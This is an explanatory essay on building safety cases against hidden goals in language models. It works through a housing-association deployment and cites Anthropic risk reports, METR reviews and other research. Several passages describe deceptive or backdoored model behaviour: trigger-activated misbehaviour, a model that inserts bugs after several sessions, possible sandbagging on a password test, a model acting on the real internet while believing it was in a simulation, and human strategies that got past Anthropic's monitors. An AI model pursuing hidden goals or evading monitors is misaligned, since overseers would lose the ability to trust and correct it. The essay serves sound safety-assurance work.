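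When Anthropic piloted its "risk reports" in 2025, it said it had avoided the term "safety case" because it was describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it had achieved a level set in advance. The reports still have the structure of a safety case. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, claims that an alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent goals and that the model could not have undermined the assessment. The second claim addresses an obvious defeater to the first.

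The published argument closest to a case about hidden goals is in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview. Apart from the reckless workarounds it already knew about, Anthropic had seen no dispositions that would significantly raise the risk. It inferred that one of three things must be true:

1. The model has no such dispositions.
2. It has some and deliberately hid them.
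3. It has some, but nothing in the assessment brought them out clearly or often enough for anyone to notice.

Anthropic considers deliberate hiding unlikely because the model is poor at keeping secrets. In one test, an investigator agent tried to extract a password that the model was told never to reveal, and no recent model could reliably protect it through a long conversation. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that the model did badly on purpose but can't rule it out. A password in a model's prompt is also probably easier to extract than a goal in its weights. Anthropic relies mainly on records of real work inside the company to address the third possibility. It says the remaining risk comes from changes in how staff use the model, such as a new set of tools that brings out behaviour nobody has seen.

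Anthropic concludes with "moderate confidence" that the model has no unknown dispositions of this kind. It also gives reasons to think the model will not cause serious harm in any of six ways, and rates none of those reasons above "moderate". Its overall verdict of "very low" risk therefore depends on combining many moderate reasons.

Outside reviewers don't always agree that a developer's report supports its conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed a different part of an earlier report, which argued that models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by researchers in safety assurance, disputes the method, arguing that alignment researchers have borrowed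 the idea of a safety case without learning enough from the industries that developed it.

### A case about one deployment

Suppose a housing association wants to use a language model to read tenants' messages, draft replies for staff to send, and propose dates for repairs. The association worries that training rewarded the model for getting complaints closed, and that the model may have learned to make tenants give up. Here, a hidden goal is an outcome nobody intended that the model steers towards across many conversations without disclosing it in its replies or reports.

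The top claim is that this version of the model, with these tools and instructions, will not pursue a hidden goal in this association's correspondence over the next six months. Three sub-claims would support it:

1. Investigators have listed the hidden goals that would matter here and would have found any that the model had.
2. The parts of the model's computation that nobody has explained do not steer its replies towards some other goal.
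3. The tests represent how tenants and staff will use and understand the model's replies for the whole six months.

Most of the evidence would have to come from the developer, because a housing association cannot inspect a commercial model's activations. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worked through a similar case for a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI coding agent. They found that customers would benefit from a safety case for the general-purpose model, which they could use as a basis for their own, but that developers do not currently supply one.

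**Goals that nobody asked about.** The first sub-claim concerns relational tacit knowledge. A goal such as "I'm trying to make tenants give up" is easy to state, so investigators know what to look for. They can question the model in several roles, build a probe for the goal, and check whether suppressing the corresponding direction changes the replies. To judge how strong the evidence is when they find nothing, they also need to know how often these methods detect the goal when it is present. The developer could train 20 copies of the model to have the goal and 20 to lack it, then give all 40 to auditors who don't know which are which. If the auditors identified nearly all the copies with the goal and wrongly flagged few of the others, finding nothing in the real model would be strong evidence that it lacks the goal, provided that the planted goals resemble goals that arise without being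 planted.

The defeater is a condition that nobody thought to test. For example, a model may discourage tenants only when they mention a lawyer. Qureshi, summarising work by the researcher Owain Evans, describes models that pass standard safety tests but behave badly when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a mention of the sea. Anthropic's auditors ran into a similar problem in the latest of four exercises with deliberately misaligned models. Audits had caught the models in the first three exercises, but this one missed a model that inserted bugs into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file.

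A longer list of questions helps, but it may still be incomplete. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi, makes this objection to Anthropic's report of August 2026, which considers eight routes from misalignment to catastrophe. People who list risks also prepare for the ones they list, so their success with those eight is weak evidence that they would handle one they hadn't listed. Natural language autoencoders can help because they don't need a question, but they leave out too much for us to rule out a risk just because they don't mention it.

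**Computation that nobody has explained.** The second sub-claim is about the skill that lies in the model's mechanism, the counterpart of somatic tacit knowledge. It is meant to cover goals that nobody has listed. Researchers would trace how a tenant's message leads to a decision to book a visit or put the tenant off. They would then test the part they could not explain by replacing it with values recorded from unrelated messages. If the decision stayed the same, the unexplained part was probably not responsible for it.

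If they did this for 10,000 randomly chosen messages and no decision changed, they could be 95% confident that the unexplained part decides fewer than about 3 in 10,000 cases of the same kind. That would be good evidence about an ordinary week's correspondence but weak evidence about a rare trigger, which the sample may not include. A proof that covered every possible message would remove this defeater, but even for tiny networks the shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees.

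No one can yet run this test on a large commercial model, because explanations of such models leave out too much. Developers therefore usually support this step indirectly. They argue that the model is not capable enough to pursue a complicated goal without leaving signs in its written reasoning or behaviour, but this argument gets weaker as models improve.

**A setting that changes.** The third sub-claim depends on collective tacit knowledge. Interpretability can help here because researchers can compare the model's activations in tests with those in real correspondence. If a direction linked to being tested is strong in one and absent in the other, the tests are a poor guide to real use. If real messages start to activate features that were never active during testing, the association knows something has changed and can investigate. Sufficient evidence would include a close match between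 the two sets of activations and a finding that tenants and staff interpret a sample of the replies as the testers did.

But the setting can change without leaving any trace in the model. Suppose that when investigators tested the model, the association closed a case once the repair was finished, and everybody wanted the model to get cases closed quickly. In spring, staff start closing cases as soon as they have booked a contractor, but tenants still take "your case is closed" to mean that the work is done. The model's tendency to close cases quickly now conceals unfinished repairs.

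A model can also be wrong about whether its environment is real. In 2026 the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, wrote to Anthropic about incidents in which models acted on the real internet during evaluations, and quoted Anthropic's account of one. Claude Mythos 5 had correctly worked out that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, but it "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". A safety case based on how a model behaves in simulations should list this kind of mistake among its defeaters.

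### Why "behaves honestly" needs evidence from tenants

The association would probably prefer a broader claim, such as "the model behaves honestly towards tenants", but investigators could not establish this by themselves, even with a complete explanation of the model.

Anthropic's August report takes a similar view of misalignment in general. In the definition Zvi quotes, a computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and "a reasonable person with full understanding of the situation" would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. This definition assumes full understanding of the mechanism but still requires someone to judge what the mechanism does. In the April update, Anthropic also notes that it may be hard to say whether some reasoning is misaligned "even with perfect interpretability".

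Reasonable people can also disagree about whether a true statement is misleading. Suppose a housing association tells tenants "we have passed your repair to our contractor" when the contractor has a ten-week backlog. The sentence is true, so a feature that detects false statements would not be active, and a housing officer might consider it routine. The association has to ask tenants to find out whether it misleads them. Suppose that 200 tenants received the sentence, that 120 of them took it to mean that someone would come within a fortnight, and that someone did come in that time for 30 of those 120. The other 90 had a false expectation, and the association could not have counted them by studying the model.

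In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that no group of experts should decide alone which harms matter. If only the developer and the landlord decide what counts as honest, tenants have no say in a standard that exists largely to protect them.

Tenants' answers are not sufficient either, because a tenant who has been deceived will not report it. A tenant who is falsely told that no plumber is available until June may believe it. Comparing the model's replies with the contractor's diary would expose the lie, and a probe might also detect it. The case for honesty therefore needs tenants' accounts of what they understood, along with records and activations that can show what information the model had.

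The association also has to keep checking after release, because usage changes, as it did with "closed". Short tests also miss behaviour that appears only over long or repeated interactions, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. The association could survey tenants every three months, track how many reopen their cases, and treat the safety case as lapsed whenever it changes the model's tools or instructions.

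Monitoring can also fail. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past the automated monitors that Anthropic runs on its internal use of Claude. The monitors caught 14 of 15 groups of attacks written by a model, but almost none that used the best strategy a human had devised. Anthropic relies partly on its models not knowing about such weaknesses. People may also not look at the records they have. According to Casar's letter, the earliest of the internet incidents happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months.

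Good monitoring limits the damage from a hidden goal, but it can't establish in advance that the model has none. Limiting the damage is often enough when people can undo the harm, as when the association apologises for a late repair and sends someone the next day. No one can undo a gas explosion, so a tenant who reports a smell of gas should reach a person without the model's involvement.

### Full articulation or several partial reasons

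The three sub-claims would be much easier to support if researchers had a full articulation of the model, covering everything that affects its replies. They could find unlisted goals by reading it instead of guessing what to ask. It would leave nothing unexplained, and they could use it to predict the model's reply to a message nobody had sent yet. They would still have to ask tenants how they understood the reply. A safety case that relied on a full articulation would fail if the articulation omitted something that mattered to one of the sub-claims, and nobody is close to having a complete one.

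A case can instead combine partial explanation with behavioural tests and monitoring. Suppose that 10% of comparable models have a hidden goal, that pre-release checks miss half of them, and that monitoring misses a fifth of those that remain. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the chance that a model has a hidden goal and escapes both is

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1%

None of these checks is impressive on its own, but together they reduce the risk tenfold. Something similar happened in Anthropic's exercise with the memory file, where the audit missed the misaligned model but monitoring detected its harmful behaviour.

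Now suppose that the goals which escape the checks are mostly ones that the model is good at concealing, so monitoring misses nine in ten of them. The chance becomes

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 4.5%

A case made of partial reasons therefore needs a separate argument that they do not all fail together. The first claim in Anthropic's August report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and Zvi notes that the report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Interpretability is probably most valuable to a mixed case at this point, because a model that can control what it writes may not be able to control its activations, so internal evidence may fail for different reasons from behavioural evidence.

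Partial explanations also contain simplifications that are strictly false. Barrett and colleagues call these "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term, and ask that a safety case list them and show that each is true enough for the decision. For example, the association's investigators might assume that the model treats every conversation separately, which is harmless while the model has no memory. If the association later gives the model a file of notes about each tenant, the assumption is no longer true enough. Anthropic's exercise shows what an audit relying on that assumption could miss.

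### Does safety require complete understanding?

Many people who work on AI safety think that a safety case does not require a full understanding of the model. Scientists still disagree about how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, but doctors have used them since the 1840s, and trials, dosage limits and monitoring during operations have made them very safe. The best argument for this view is that a safety claim concerns only certain outcomes in a certain setting. An investigator needs to know only enough to tell whether those outcomes will occur, and most of what a model has learned is irrelevant to them. The association doesn't need to know how its model composes a limerick, and if it knows too little about something that does matter, it can restrict what the model is able to do.

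Barrett and colleagues require much more understanding, but they too ask only that it be sufficient. They worry that AI tools can now produce a safety case that looks coherent but that nobody understands. They therefore want decision-makers to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. Decision-makers should also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone.

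The analogy with anaesthetics is limited because a model, unlike a drug, may behave differently when it is being tested. The argument that highly capable systems will require complete understanding starts from this difference. If a model with a hidden goal were capable enough to pass every test that a model without one would pass, testing would never detect the goal, and a clean result on any number of tests would provide no information. Monitoring would also fail if the model could tell when a bad action would go unnoticed. That would leave only evidence from inside the model, and the goal could be in whatever part a partial explanation didn't cover. Barez and colleagues warn more cautiously that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly as models grow.

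Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the case that models won't commit sabotage can at first be fairly simple and rely on what they are unable to do. The standard is much higher for models that can automate AI research. By then AI systems may be producing much of the evidence about their own safety, so developers should consider carefully whether the systems have manipulated it. Even then, the policy doesn't require a complete understanding of the models, and the case can also rely on monitoring and on restrictions on what the models can access.

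The argument shows that behavioural tests can become worthless against a sufficiently capable model. It is less convincing as an argument for *complete* understanding. Investigators would need to know that nothing in the unexplained part can steer the model's actions towards a hidden goal, but they wouldn't need to know everything that part does. In a large network, though, ruling this out may take almost as much work as a full explanation, and nobody has done it for any model in commercial use.

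Developers can also choose not to deploy the model. Barrett and colleagues observe that it may be useful to know that we cannot understand a highly advanced system. If nobody can answer the defeaters, the safety case has failed, and the developer should keep the model out of that setting or restrict what it can do there. The housing association can accept knowing little about its model because staff read every reply and can correct most mistakes. A company that wants a model to design and test its own successor needs to understand that model far better, because the model would be producing much of the evidence that its mistakes were under control.
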